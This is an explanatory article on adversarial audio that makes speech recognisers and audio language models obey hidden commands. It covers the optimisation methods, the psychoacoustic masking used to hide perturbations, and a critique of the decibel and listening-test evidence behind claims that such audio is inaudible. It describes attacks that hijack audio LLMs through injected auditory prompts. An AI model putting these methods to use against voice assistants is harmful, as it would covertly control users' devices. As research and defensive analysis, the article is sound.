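# Adversarial audio that people do not hear and speech recognisers obey

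## What the attack does and what "inaudible" can mean

An audio adversarial example is a recording altered so that speech recognition software transcribes words nobody spoke, while people still hear the original speech. The attacker computes a sound, usually faint, and adds it to the recording. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, made one from a voice saying "without the dataset the article is useless". People who play the altered file still hear that sentence, but DeepSpeech, the recogniser the two researchers attacked, transcribes it as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

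The two sentences come from Carlini's web page *Audio Adversarial Examples*, where visitors can play both files. In the accompanying paper, *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong sentences for each, and got DeepSpeech to write the chosen sentence in every case. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), the software that turns recorded speech into text, also determines which command a voice assistant carries out. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) therefore worry that radio or television broadcasts could place shopping orders or give an attacker control of a smart home, including its cameras and alarms.

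Accounts of the Berkeley attack differ on what people hear. The Register's reporter reasoned in *Audio tweaked just 0.1% to fool speech recognition engines* (2018) that a human would not notice anything wrong because the two waveforms are 99.9 per cent identical. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* went further and described the result as audio that "sounds identical to the original". Carlini calls the difference "subtle" and invites visitors to listen closely for it. Distinguishing these claims requires a little acoustics.

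### Sound as a list of numbers

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, and the sequence of samples is the waveform. Most research on these attacks uses 16,000 samples a second. Carlini and Wagner store each sample as a 16-bit whole number, from −32,768 to 32,767. At that rate, four seconds of speech is a list of 64,000 numbers, and the attacker can change any of them.

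A recording at this rate cannot hold frequencies above 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate. Human hearing runs from about 20 to 20,000 Hz. The added sound therefore lies inside the range that people hear, in the same region as the speech, and its pitch does nothing to hide it. (Ultrasonic commands, a separate kind of attack, do rely on pitch.)

Researchers compare the strength of sounds in decibels (dB). For two amplitudes A and B, the difference in decibels is 20 · log₁₀(A/B), so 20 dB means that one amplitude is ten times the other, and 6 dB means that it is about twice the other. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so for energies the factor is 10 instead of 20. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the energy of the original recording relative to the energy of the added sound, in decibels. At an SNR of 20 dB, the added sound has a tenth of the recording's amplitude and a hundredth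 of its energy.

Decibels measure a sound relative to a reference. A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares two sounds in the same file, so it stays the same at any volume. Hearing research usually uses a fixed reference pressure of 20 micropascals, close to that of the faintest 1,000 Hz tone a young person with healthy ears can hear. An audio file doesn't specify the sound pressure at the ear, which depends on the listener's volume setting, so nobody can tell from the file alone whether a faint addition will be loud enough to hear.

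### From samples to text

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) divides a typical recogniser into four stages. The first filters out frequencies outside the range of the voice and drops stretches that are too quiet. The second cuts the rest into short frames, usually of about 20 milliseconds, and computes a set of numbers, called features, for each one. In the third, a statistical model, which in recent systems is a neural network, predicts text from the features. The fourth ranks the candidate texts using grammar and similar knowledge.

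The features nearly always start from a short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which gives the strength and phase of each frequency in each frame. In the notation of Schönherr and colleagues, it is

X(t, k) = Σ x(t, n) · w(n) · e^(−i2πkn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

Here x(t, n) is sample number n of frame number t, and N is the number of samples in a frame. The weights w(n) usually fade the frame out towards its ends, so that the cut itself does not add spurious frequencies. Each k corresponds to a frequency of k times the sampling rate divided by N. For each k, the calculation multiplies the frame by a wave of that frequency and adds up the products. The sum is large if the frame contains a similar wave; otherwise the products mostly cancel. The result is a complex number, a + ib. Its size gives the strength of the frequency, and its angle gives the phase, which is the wave's position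 in its cycle when the frame begins.

No single frame length N gives fine detail in both time and frequency. A frame of 20 milliseconds has 320 samples at the usual sampling rate, and its frequencies are 50 Hz apart. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) use frames of 2,048 samples to estimate what a listener will miss. The frequencies are then less than 8 Hz apart, but each frame lasts 128 milliseconds, long enough to include several speech sounds.

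A spectrogram shows the squared size of each X(t, k), which is a² + b², in decibels as a colour, with time running across and frequency running upward. It leaves out the phase, which is the angle of X(t, k). Reversing the sign of every sample in a recording, for instance, gives a different waveform with exactly the same spectrogram.

Many recognisers discard phase too. Schönherr and colleagues attack a version of Kaldi, a widely used research toolkit, whose features are the logarithms of the squared sizes. They say it leaves out phase because phase is not relevant for speech recognition. With logarithmic features, a faint sound can change the features a good deal if it falls where the speech is weak. Suppose, leaving phase aside, that the added sound contributes 100 units of energy at each of two frequencies. The feature rises by less than a thousandth of a decibel where the speech already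 has a million units, but by 3 dB where it has only 100.

DeepSpeech and Lingvo, a Google recogniser that Qin and colleagues attack, work from a coarser version of the same information. To compute mel features, the software pools neighbouring frequencies into bands that are narrow at low pitch and wide at high pitch, roughly matching how people judge distances in pitch. It then takes the logarithm of each band's value. DeepSpeech applies one further transform, which condenses these values into a shorter list called the mel-frequency cepstrum.

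The three recognisers, all from the 2010s, differ more in how they get from features to words. DeepSpeech takes 50 frames a second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, a space and a blank. The decoder then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Each frame yields at most one character, so the output cannot exceed 50 characters a second. Carlini and Wagner produced altered recordings that reach this limit, which is far faster than anyone talks. In Kaldi, the network estimates probabilities for small units of speech sound, and a search through a dictionary and a grammar finds the most likely sentence. Lingvo uses a single network that produces the text directly.

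### Adversarial examples and how researchers score them

The adversarial example is x' = x + δ, where x is the original recording and δ (delta) is the perturbation, the sound added to it sample by sample. An attacker normally computes a new δ for each recording, but Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, study "universal" perturbations, where one δ is used for many recordings of the same spoken command.

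An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the recogniser's transcription at all. This is an easy standard to meet for speech. Carlini and Wagner point out that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" would count. In a targeted attack, the adversary chooses the target transcription in advance, and Carlini and Wagner report success only when the output matches it exactly. Their attack is also a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows everything about the recogniser, including the parameters of its neural network. The attacker can therefore calculate whether raising or lowering each sample in the file brings the output closer to the target, and repeat the adjustment many times. They feed the result to DeepSpeech as a file. These particular examples stop working when they are played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

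The usual score is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the recogniser's output divided by the number of words in a reference text. If the reference is "okay google browse to evil dot com" and the output is "okay google browse evil dot calm", one word is missing and another is wrong, so the WER is 2/7, or 29%. The WER can exceed 100% because the output can have more words than the reference. This happens when an attack partly fails and the recogniser outputs the spoken sentence along with the target or in place of it. Schönherr and colleagues measured an average WER of 138% after 500 rounds of adjustment with their tightest limit on the added sound.

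A word error rate (WER) can be interpreted only if the reference text is known, because a low WER favours the attacker when measured against the target sentence and the user when measured against the words actually spoken. Qin and colleagues report both measures for the same thousand recordings. On the untouched files, Lingvo had a WER of 4.47% and got 58.6% of the sentences entirely right. On the altered files, it transcribed the attacker's sentence without error every time.

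### Why a listener can miss a sound

The threshold of hearing in quiet is the level of the faintest tone that a listener can hear when there is no other sound. People need a much higher level to hear a very low or very high tone than one in the middle of the range. The threshold also varies between people and tends to rise with age at high frequencies. Near the threshold, a listener hears the tone on some occasions and misses it on others, so researchers define the threshold as the level at which people detect the tone in a fixed share of trials, often half.

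Other sounds raise this threshold. A strong tone at 1,000 Hz can make a weaker one at 1,100 Hz inaudible, although the weaker tone would be easy to hear alone. This effect is called frequency masking. The usual explanation is that each place in the cochlea, the hearing organ of the inner ear, responds to a band of frequencies, called its auditory filter. When a loud sound and a faint one fall within the same band, the loud one dominates the response. Masking weakens as the two sounds move apart in frequency, and when the masking sound is loud, its effect extends further above its own frequency than below it. MP3 compression uses masking to store less detail where the listener would not hear the loss.

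Masking also works across time. A loud sound can hide a faint one that follows it within roughly a tenth of a second or precedes it by up to about 20 milliseconds.

Both effects occur in the listener, so the masked sound is still in the file and the recogniser's STFT includes it. If the recogniser uses logarithmic features, an attacker should gain most by adding sound at weak frequencies next to strong ones, because the strong frequencies mask the addition and the logarithm magnifies it.

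### Three claims that go under one word

The article in The Gradient makes the strictest claim, that the altered file is undetectable, meaning that listeners cannot tell it from the original even when they compare the two. Qin and colleagues define "imperceptible" the same way. Masking theory is relevant to this claim because a perturbation that stays below the listener's threshold at every moment and frequency leaves no audible difference between the files. Testing the claim requires a comparison, such as the ABX test that Vadillo and Santana describe. A listener hears the clean file and the altered one, then one of the two again, and says which it was. Someone who hears no difference will be right half the time, but a score near half is weak evidence that the files are indistinguishable if there were few listeners or they did not try hard. Listeners can also report a difference that does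 not exist, as they did in 15% of answers when Qin and colleagues played them the same file twice.

Ratings of quality or similarity are weaker evidence that an attack is inaudible. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports a study in which 200 volunteers heard an original music clip and two altered versions, then chose the version that sounded closer to the original. Such answers can rank attacks, but they cannot show that listeners would fail to notice the best one.

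The reporter at The Register made a milder claim, that a person who hears only the altered recording will not report anything wrong. The alteration may still be easy to notice next to the original. Carlini's remark that the difference is subtle but audible is compatible with this claim but not with the stricter one. The milder claim usually matters more for security, because the victim of an attack does not have the clean file for comparison. Testing it means playing single clips, some altered and some clean, and asking listeners whether anything sounds wrong. The clean clips are essential because listeners sometimes report noise in those too. Qin and colleagues found that people reported noise in 19% of clean clips in one experiment, but in only 6% when the other clips in the test were plainly noisy.

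Small details of the set-up also matter. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) asked participants whether a single clip was clean, but the embedded player also showed a small picture of the waveform, so they could judge by sight as well as sound.

The third claim is that nobody can understand the hidden words, which can be true even if everyone hears noise. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, hid short phrases in music and asked 25 people about each of six clips. Depending on the clip, 32% to 56% heard something abnormal; one listener compared it to "a bad Skype connection or phone call". When told that the clip contained a voice and asked for the words, no one gave the right phrase. Yakura and Sakuma conclude that their examples are "almost unnoticeable", but their figures are much better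 evidence that listeners cannot understand the words than that they do not notice anything. They did not ask about any clean clips, so we cannot tell how many of the reports of something abnormal were prompted by the question.

Researchers test understanding by asking people to write down what they hear, and the results can vary greatly with the phrase. In their 2016 experiments, Carlini and colleagues distorted spoken commands into harsh noise that phones still obeyed. Listeners understood the distorted "OK Google" 22% of the time, against 89% for the normal version, but they understood the distorted "call 911" 94% of the time, slightly more often than the normal one. Prior knowledge also matters. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) withhold the text of their samples on the web page for *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* because, they warn,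 the audio becomes understandable as soon as a listener knows the text.

People may also understand more than they can transcribe. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) tested people on synthetic commands that earlier researchers had described as unintelligible. Subjects could not freely transcribe the commands, but they could tell them from closely matched sounds that contained no speech. They could also complete common phrases and solve simple sums presented in the same kind of audio. These results may not hold for a sentence hidden under clear speech, because the listener then has an intelligible sentence to attend to.

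All three claims are about human listeners, but a defender can also run software on the file. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier work for treating an attack that people cannot perceive as undetectable.

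## Loudness measurements: how faint the added sound is

Carlini and Wagner report no listening test in their 2018 paper. Their evidence that people will hardly hear the perturbation consists of decibel figures and samples posted online. For several of the newest attacks on speech systems, decibel figures are the only evidence of stealth.

### How Carlini and Wagner kept the perturbation small

The attack needs a number, called the loss, that falls as DeepSpeech comes closer to writing the target transcription. Because DeepSpeech merges repeated characters and drops blanks, many frame-by-frame sequences produce the same text. With three frames, for example, "ab" can come from "a, a, b", "a, b, b", "a, b, blank", "a, blank, b" or "blank, a, b". The probability of one sequence is the product of the probabilities of its characters. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of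 all the sequences that produce it. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that sum, so a text that is certain has a loss of 0. If each of the five sequences has a probability of 0.02, "ab" has a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 2.3.

Engineers use the same quantity, the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, to train recognisers. As The Gradient explains, the attack keeps the network fixed and changes the recording, which is the reverse of training.

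Lowering the loss alone could produce a loud perturbation, so Carlini and Wagner look for the δ that minimises

|δ|² + c · loss(x + δ, target), subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ.

The first term is the energy of the perturbation, and the constant c sets the trade-off between keeping that energy low and lowering the loss. The limit τ (tau) caps the largest sample of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner start with a high cap, then lower it and resume the search each time they find a perturbation that works, until the search fails. The procedure returns the faintest perturbation it can find for that recording and sentence, but it doesn't model hearing, so a person may still hear the result.

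Their measure of relative loudness compares the two largest samples:

dB_x(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(largest |δᵢ| / largest |xᵢ|).

More negative values mean a fainter perturbation. The mean was −31 dB, which corresponds to a perturbation peak 2.8% as high as the speech peak. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB, or 18%, to −45 dB, or 0.6%. Carlini and Wagner compare 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. But people can hear that noise when the talking stops. A year later, Qin and colleagues, including Carlini, wrote that humans easily identify the perturbations in the targeted attacks of the time.

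The level also depends on what the attacker wants. Each extra character in the target sentence raises it by about 0.1 dB. Filling the output to the maximum of 50 characters a second required a mean level of −18 dB, and making classical music transcribe as speech required −20 dB. Making DeepSpeech write nothing was easiest, at below −45 dB. An example that survives MP3 compression needs a perturbation about 15 dB stronger.

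Carlini and Wagner also made the perturbation fainter by changing the loss function. The CTC loss keeps rewarding changes to characters that DeepSpeech already transcribes as the target requires, which makes the perturbation louder than necessary. A second loss, which ignores those characters, brought the mean down to −38 dB. However, these examples work reliably only if the recogniser takes the most likely character in each frame. When it compares whole candidate sentences instead, its output often resembles the target without matching it.

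### What "99.9% similar" measures

Carlini and Wagner's abstract describes the altered waveform as "over 99.9% similar" to the original, but they never define similarity. The Register took the phrase to mean that the attack changes the waveform by 0.1 per cent. A 0.1 per cent change in amplitude would put the perturbation 60 dB below the speech, since 20 · log₁₀(0.001) = −60. The reported mean of −31 dB corresponds to an amplitude 28 times as large.

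The phrase probably refers to energy, which fits it much better than amplitude does. A perturbation 31 dB below the speech has about 0.028 times its amplitude. Squaring that gives about 0.0008, or 0.08% of the speech's energy, which leaves just over 99.9%. The match is approximate because the decibel figures compare peaks, not energies. The phrase also describes only the average example, since a perturbation at −15 dB has 3.2% of the energy.

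*SirenAttack* (2019), which describes another attack on speech recognisers, equates an average SNR of 18.72 dB with "less than 2% distortion". This percentage also makes most sense as a measure of energy, because at that SNR the perturbation has 1.3% of the speech's energy but 11.6% of its amplitude.

Either percentage is a poor guide to audibility, because people hear over a very wide range of levels. Conversational speech reaches a listener at about 60 dB above the standard reference pressure. A sound 31 dB fainter arrives at 29 dB, which a person with healthy ears can easily hear in a silent room. If that person misses it, the speech or some other noise must be covering it.

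### Why a faint perturbation is enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) offers an explanation that does not depend on the details of any network. Suppose that a recogniser computes a single score by multiplying each sample by a weight and adding up the products:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Adding a perturbation δ to the recording changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. One second of audio has 16,000 samples. Let every weight be either +w or −w, and every sample of δ either +ε or −ε.

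An attacker who knows the weights gives each δᵢ the same sign as its weight. Every product is then +wε, and the score rises by 16,000wε. With random signs, about half the products are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. The typical change, measured as a standard deviation, is √16,000 · wε, or about 126wε. The aligned perturbation therefore moves the score about 126 times as far as random noise with the same peak and energy. The noise would have to be 42 dB stronger to have the same effect.

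If the speech samples have typical amplitude A and are unrelated to the weights, their contributions to the score mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 126wA. An aligned perturbation 31 dB fainter has an amplitude of 0.028A, but its many small changes all push the score in the same direction, so it contributes about 450wA, more than three times as much.

Real weights differ in size, unlike those in the toy model. If they follow a bell curve, the advantage of 126 falls to about 101, and if a few samples dominate the score, it is much smaller. Weights also tend to shrink as the input grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) accounts for this and proves that, before training, the vulnerability of many standard networks grows with the square root of the input size, rather than in direct proportion to it as the simple linear argument predicts.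 Smaller weights reduce the effects of aligned and random perturbations by the same factor, so the toy model's ratio between them does not change.

Nonlinearity is a bigger problem. If DeepSpeech behaved like the toy model, an attacker could work out the best sign for each sample once and take a single step in that direction. Carlini and Wagner tried this, and the loss fell quickly at first but levelled off well short of producing the target sentence. They attribute this to the calculation of the features and the many rounds of processing in the network, which change the best direction along the way. Their own attack recomputes the direction after every small step. It also has to control 50 frames of output for each second of audio, rather than a single score. The toy model explains why direction can matter more than loudness, but it cannot predict how loud a perturbation DeepSpeech requires.

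Comparisons with random noise support that explanation. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) tests a single computed perturbation on many recordings. With its amplitude capped at 100 on the 16-bit scale, the perturbation succeeded 65% of the time, and random noise with the same cap did far worse.

Evidence from images also suggests that larger inputs are easier to attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that, for one set of pictures, the average squared change needed for a targeted attack fell 26-fold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. Carlini and Wagner likewise found longer recordings easier to alter, but they suggest a different reason. A longer recording contains more sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep those that fit the target.

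### Three other ways to score a perturbation

Carlini and Wagner's measure depends on two samples, the largest in the speech and the largest in the perturbation. The SNR uses all of them:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Σxᵢ² / Σδᵢ²).

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a fainter perturbation. The SNR is calculated from the total energy over the whole recording, so it doesn't reflect when the added sound occurs. For example, a recording might be half speech, with an amplitude of 1,000, and half pause, with faint room noise of amplitude 5. One perturbation might rise and fall with the speech, while another is a steady hiss.

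| | Amplitude during speech | Amplitude during pause | SNR | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 1,000 | 5 | – | – |
| Perturbation that follows the speech | 50 | 0.25 | 26 dB | 26 dB |
| Steady hiss | 35 | 35 | 26 dB | 6 dB |

The first perturbation is 26 dB below the recording at every moment, so the speech may mask it. The hiss is 17 dB above the room noise in the pause, so at normal volume a listener will hear it whenever the speaker stops. Yet the two have the same SNR, and the hiss is fainter by Carlini and Wagner's measure, at −29 dB against −26 dB, because its peak is lower. A cap on the largest sample does not prevent an attack from filling the pauses with audible hiss.

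Segmental SNR separates the two cases. It is the average of the SNRs, in decibels, of short frames, so quiet frames count as much as loud ones. *Dompteur* (2021), which presents a defence for speech recognisers, uses it as a stand-in for perceived quality. The researchers call it only a rough approximation, and they later asked listeners to judge the quality. Like the ordinary SNR, it does not account for frequency. A perturbation at the strong frequencies of a vowel can get the same score as one at frequencies where the speech has almost no energy, although the vowel is much more likely to mask the first.

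Mel-cepstral distance (MCD) does take account of frequency. It compares the mel-frequency cepstra of the two recordings, which describe the broad shape of the spectrum in each frame. For one frame, the usual formula is

MCD = (10 / ln 10) · √(2 · Σ(cₖ − c′ₖ)²),

where cₖ and c′ₖ are the numbers for the original and the altered recording. Software averages the result over all frames. The factor in front converts natural logarithms into decibels. Identical cepstra give 0, and larger values mean a greater change. The scale has no fixed point below which a change becomes inaudible.

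### Attacks on newer systems

DeepSpeech is now old. Researchers have since attacked OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, Facebook's speech network wav2vec 2.0, and audio language models, which take in sound with a text or spoken request and write an answer.

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) computes a single perturbation for each of three commands, such as "unlock the door", and adds it to thousands of recordings. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) aims to disrupt the transcription of live speech. Its system takes the start of a sentence, uses a language model to predict the next words, and produces a perturbation to cover them. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alters clips so that a model asked about one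 gives the attacker's answer or takes an action such as sending an email.

| Attack | System | Access assumed | Success | Stealth measure | Did people listen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziv and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio, through its Whisper encoder | The encoder's parameters, but not the language model's | 72.8% to 92.6%, depending on the command | Largest sample at most 0.02 | No test reported |
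| Xie and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 | The recogniser's parameters in training; only earlier speech during the attack | WER up from 2% to 35.6% at best | SNR of 20 dB | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 13 audio language models | All parameters, but not the user's request | Averages of 79% to 96% | SNR of 28.6 to 30.1 dB; MCD of 2.4 to 4.2 | No |

Ziv and colleagues' cap is the weakest of these stealth measures. Their limit of 0.02, on the usual scale from −1 to 1, is about 655 in 16-bit numbers. According to *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, Carlini and Wagner's examples stayed within 100 and those of Qin and colleagues within 400, and a perturbation of 500 is "fairly perceptible". A cap also does not account for the level of the speech. A perturbation that reaches 0.02 is 28 dB below the clip's peak if the clip peaks at half the available range, but only 14 dB below it if the clip peaks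 at a tenth. The same perturbation goes into every clip, so it is loudest relative to the speech in the quiet ones. Ziv and colleagues call the result "perceptually subtle", but besides the cap they offer only spectrograms as evidence. They tested five random noises with the same cap, and none ever triggered a command.

Xie and colleagues reject such caps because the caps correlate poorly with what people hear, and fix the SNR instead. They present their 20 dB limit as a way to keep the sound imperceptible, but do not check whether it does.

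Their results do show that the SNR is a poor guide to the effect on a recogniser. White noise at 20 dB left the WER of wav2vec 2.0 within 0.2 percentage points of its value on clean speech. The computed perturbation raised the WER to between 11.3% and 35.6%, depending on how much speech the system had heard and how long it then waited. The same kind of perturbation barely affected a small version of Whisper, whose WER stayed within about 1.5 points of its 4% on clean speech.

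### A perturbation shaped like an echo

Chen and colleagues pass each short stretch of the recording through a filter that starts out as the measured echo of a real room. The attack then adjusts the filters, with a penalty for straying from the sound of that room. The changes should sound like reverberation, which people hear every day, rather than electronic noise.

Filtering works well by the team's own measures. Across speech, everyday sounds and music, the filtered clips had SNRs of 28.6 to 30.1 dB. Clips with ordinary added noise had SNRs of 22.2 to 27.2 dB when the attack penalised the noise's energy, and 9.9 to 14.7 dB when it capped the noise's largest sample.

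These figures have different reference points, however. Chen and colleagues compare the noisy clips with the original recordings, but the filtered clips with a copy to which they have already added reverberation. They do this for fairness, and it isolates the part of the change that is not ordinary reverberation. But the SNR of about 29 dB does not measure how far a filtered clip is from the attacker's original recording, and reverberation alone can make that distance large. A single echo at half the amplitude of the speech gives an SNR of about 6 dB against the dry recording, and many people would take it for the sound of an ordinary room. A clip with a poor SNR may therefore not sound suspicious to anyone.

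The attack therefore supports the claim that people who hear only the altered clip will not notice anything wrong, but it poorly supports the stricter claim that they cannot tell it from the original, because a listener who has both can notice the added room acoustics. Chen and colleagues aimed for audio that is perceptually indistinguishable from the harmless version, but they did not test it on human subjects. They used PESQ, a software estimate of speech quality on a scale that ends near 4.5. The filtered speech scored 3.16, which is better than the 2.23 for noise with an energy penalty but well below the score for an exact copy.

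The measures also give conflicting results. Of the three types of clip, everyday sounds had the lowest SNR, which suggests the most audible change, but also the lowest MCD, which suggests the least audible change. Chen and colleagues attribute the low MCD to the frequent silences in those clips.

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) studies a snippet of sound that makes Whisper stop transcribing early. It reports that, for smaller versions of Whisper, the snippet can be made less audible and keep most of its effect. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes an attack that places a computed sound before the speech. It reports SNRs and an online listening study with 20 people. The researchers told participants that the clips were normal recordings of everyday sounds and did not mention any attack.

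At the other extreme, *SoundBreak* (2026) reports attacks on models that combine sound with other inputs. Two of the attacks raised Whisper's WER by about 96 and 97 percentage points. Their SNRs, calculated to ignore overall volume, were −1.8 and −11.5 dB, so the added sound had 1.5 and 14 times the energy of the original. These attacks show that Whisper can fail, but they do not show whether it fails on sounds that people miss.

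### How well loudness figures track hearing

According to Vadillo and Santana, earlier work on speech assumed that distortion below −32 dB on the conventional measure was acceptable. Their demonstration page includes perturbations near that level that they describe as easily detectable. It also gives each one's score on their own measure. A perturbation at −30 dB on the conventional measure scores −13 dB on theirs, while one at −35 dB scores −8 dB, so the one that is fainter on the conventional measure is louder on theirs. Their method takes into account which parts of a recording make a perturbation easiest to detect. But in a University of the Basque Country article about the work, Vadillo calls the problem open and expects different kinds of audio to need different measures.

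*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* measures the mismatch between signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and perceived similarity. In the study, 200 volunteers judged 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. The researchers compared people's ranking of the clips with the ranking by SNR, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.18 when people rated similarity and 0.26 when they chose the closer of two versions. A measure based on a model of hearing was only slightly better on the second task, at 0.31.

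These correlations probably understate how useful the SNR is for added noise. Some of the clips were altered in pitch or speed, and a clip played 1% too fast soon differs from the original at almost every sample, although it sounds nearly the same. The researchers also made the alterations without attacking any system. Their result is a good reason not to use the SNR to compare different kinds of alteration, but it is weaker evidence against using it to compare two similar noises added to the same speech.

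Listeners can miss a faint perturbation. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) describes an attack on software that cleans up speech. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers with good equipment compared clean and altered clips, and on average did little better than guessing. This evidence comes from the listeners' answers rather than a decibel measurement.

A decibel figure is enough to establish inaudibility only if the perturbation stays below the threshold of hearing even in a silent pause. With speech at 60 dB, the perturbation would have to be roughly 60 dB quieter than the speech, and quieter still if the listener turns up the volume. The attacks described here are far louder than that, except possibly the faintest examples. Whether anyone hears them depends on how well the speech and the room noise mask them at each moment and frequency, which a single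 number for the whole recording does not measure.

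## Spectrogram comparisons and the argument from the cochlea

Unlike a single decibel figure, a spectrogram can reveal where a perturbation lies relative to the speech. Researchers often print the spectrograms of the original and altered recordings side by side, and the two usually look almost the same. A common explanation of why people miss the attack starts from that resemblance:

1. The spectrograms of the two recordings look alike.
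2. The cochlea computes something like a short-time Fourier transform (STFT).
3. The ear therefore sends the brain nearly the same signal for both recordings.
4. The listener therefore hears no difference.

The steps of this argument come from different researchers. Schönherr and colleagues supply the first when they write of "negligible differences" between two of their spectrograms. Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021) come closest to the second in *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, where they describe the cochlea as a filter bank that turns sound into two-dimensional spectrograms. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* makes only the weaker claim that hearing is easier to analyse by frequency than by waveform. Neither Schönherr's team nor Kavalerov's infers from these points alone that people hear nothing. Schönherr's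 team relies on a model of masking and on listeners, and Kavalerov's team reports that its own perturbations are audible.

Step 1 currently depends on the reader's eyesight and on how the figure is printed. The argument is stronger with numbers, which can be obtained by dividing the sound into short frames and into bands about as wide as an auditory filter. The two recordings must sound the same if three conditions hold: the level in every band and frame changes by less than a listener can detect (around 1 dB for most sounds at a comfortable volume), the ear passes on only these levels, and the brain cannot detect smaller changes by combining many bands and frames. Each condition can be tested by measurement, and the published spectrograms are mainly evidence about the first.

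### The "space invader" spectrograms

Schönherr and colleagues show four panels for one recording from their attack on Kaldi. In the recording, a speaker reads a news sentence that begins "The Disney project is scheduled for completion in nineteen eighty eight" and gives an estimated cost of 250 million. Kaldi transcribes the altered version as "I am a space invader coming for you".

The first panel is the spectrogram of the original and the second that of the altered recording. These are the two that the researchers describe as differing negligibly. The third shows the difference between them, calculated as

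D(t, k) = 20 · log₁₀(|S(t, k) − M(t, k)| / max |S|),

where S and M are the STFTs of the original and the altered recording, and max |S| is the largest value anywhere in the original. The STFT of a sum is the sum of the STFTs, so if S and M are the full complex numbers, M − S is the STFT of the perturbation alone. The third panel is then a spectrogram of the added sound, with levels relative to the loudest point in the speech.

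Readers who compare the first two panels look for places where the level has changed. It is easy to confuse that change with the level of the added sound, which the third panel shows. The added sound can be substantial even where the level has hardly changed between the first two panels.

The fourth panel shows the hearing thresholds, the levels below which a masking model predicts that an added sound will be inaudible in this recording. To judge audibility, a reader would have to compare the third panel with the fourth, point by point. The attack makes this comparison and scales back its changes wherever they approach the thresholds. But in most of their experiments, Schönherr and colleagues let the perturbation exceed the thresholds by a set number of decibels, because the attack then succeeds more often. When listeners in their study could compare the versions directly, they usually rated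 the original higher. "Negligible" therefore understates the audible difference, although it is a fair description of how the spectrograms look.

### The arithmetic of the colour scale

Suppose that the speech has a component at 60 dB and the perturbation has one at 30 dB at the same frequency. The perturbation's amplitude is 10^(−30/20), or 0.032, times that of the speech. When the peaks of the two waves coincide, the total amplitude is 1.032 times the original and the level rises by 0.27 dB, the largest possible increase. The largest possible decrease is 0.28 dB, when the peaks of one wave meet the troughs of the other.

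The colours in a spectrogram often cover a range of about 80 dB, so the largest change the perturbation can make is roughly 1/300 of the scale. In an image with 256 colours, each step is 0.31 dB, so the perturbation can shift a colour by at most one step, which nobody can see.

The same perturbation has a very different effect on weaker parts of the speech.

| Speech component | Level after adding 30 dB | Change when the waves are a quarter of a cycle apart |
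|---|---|---|
| 60 dB | 59.7 to 60.3 dB | 0.004 dB |
| 40 dB | 36.7 to 42.4 dB | 0.4 dB |
| 20 dB | 26.7 to 32.4 dB | 10.4 dB |

In the last row, the level typically rises by about 10 dB, an eighth of the colour scale, which a reader can see. A perturbation is therefore visible in a spectrogram only where the speech is weak. Hearing is similar in that a strong component masks a weak sound at the same frequency, and to that extent comparing spectrograms is informative.

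But a strong component also masks sounds at neighbouring frequencies and moments, and a spectrogram does not represent this. The 10 dB rise in the last row changes the colour of the affected point by the same amount wherever it occurs. The voice will usually mask the rise if it occurs at 1,100 Hz while the voice has 60 dB at 1,000 Hz, but a listener in a quiet room can hear a sound at 30 dB during a pause.

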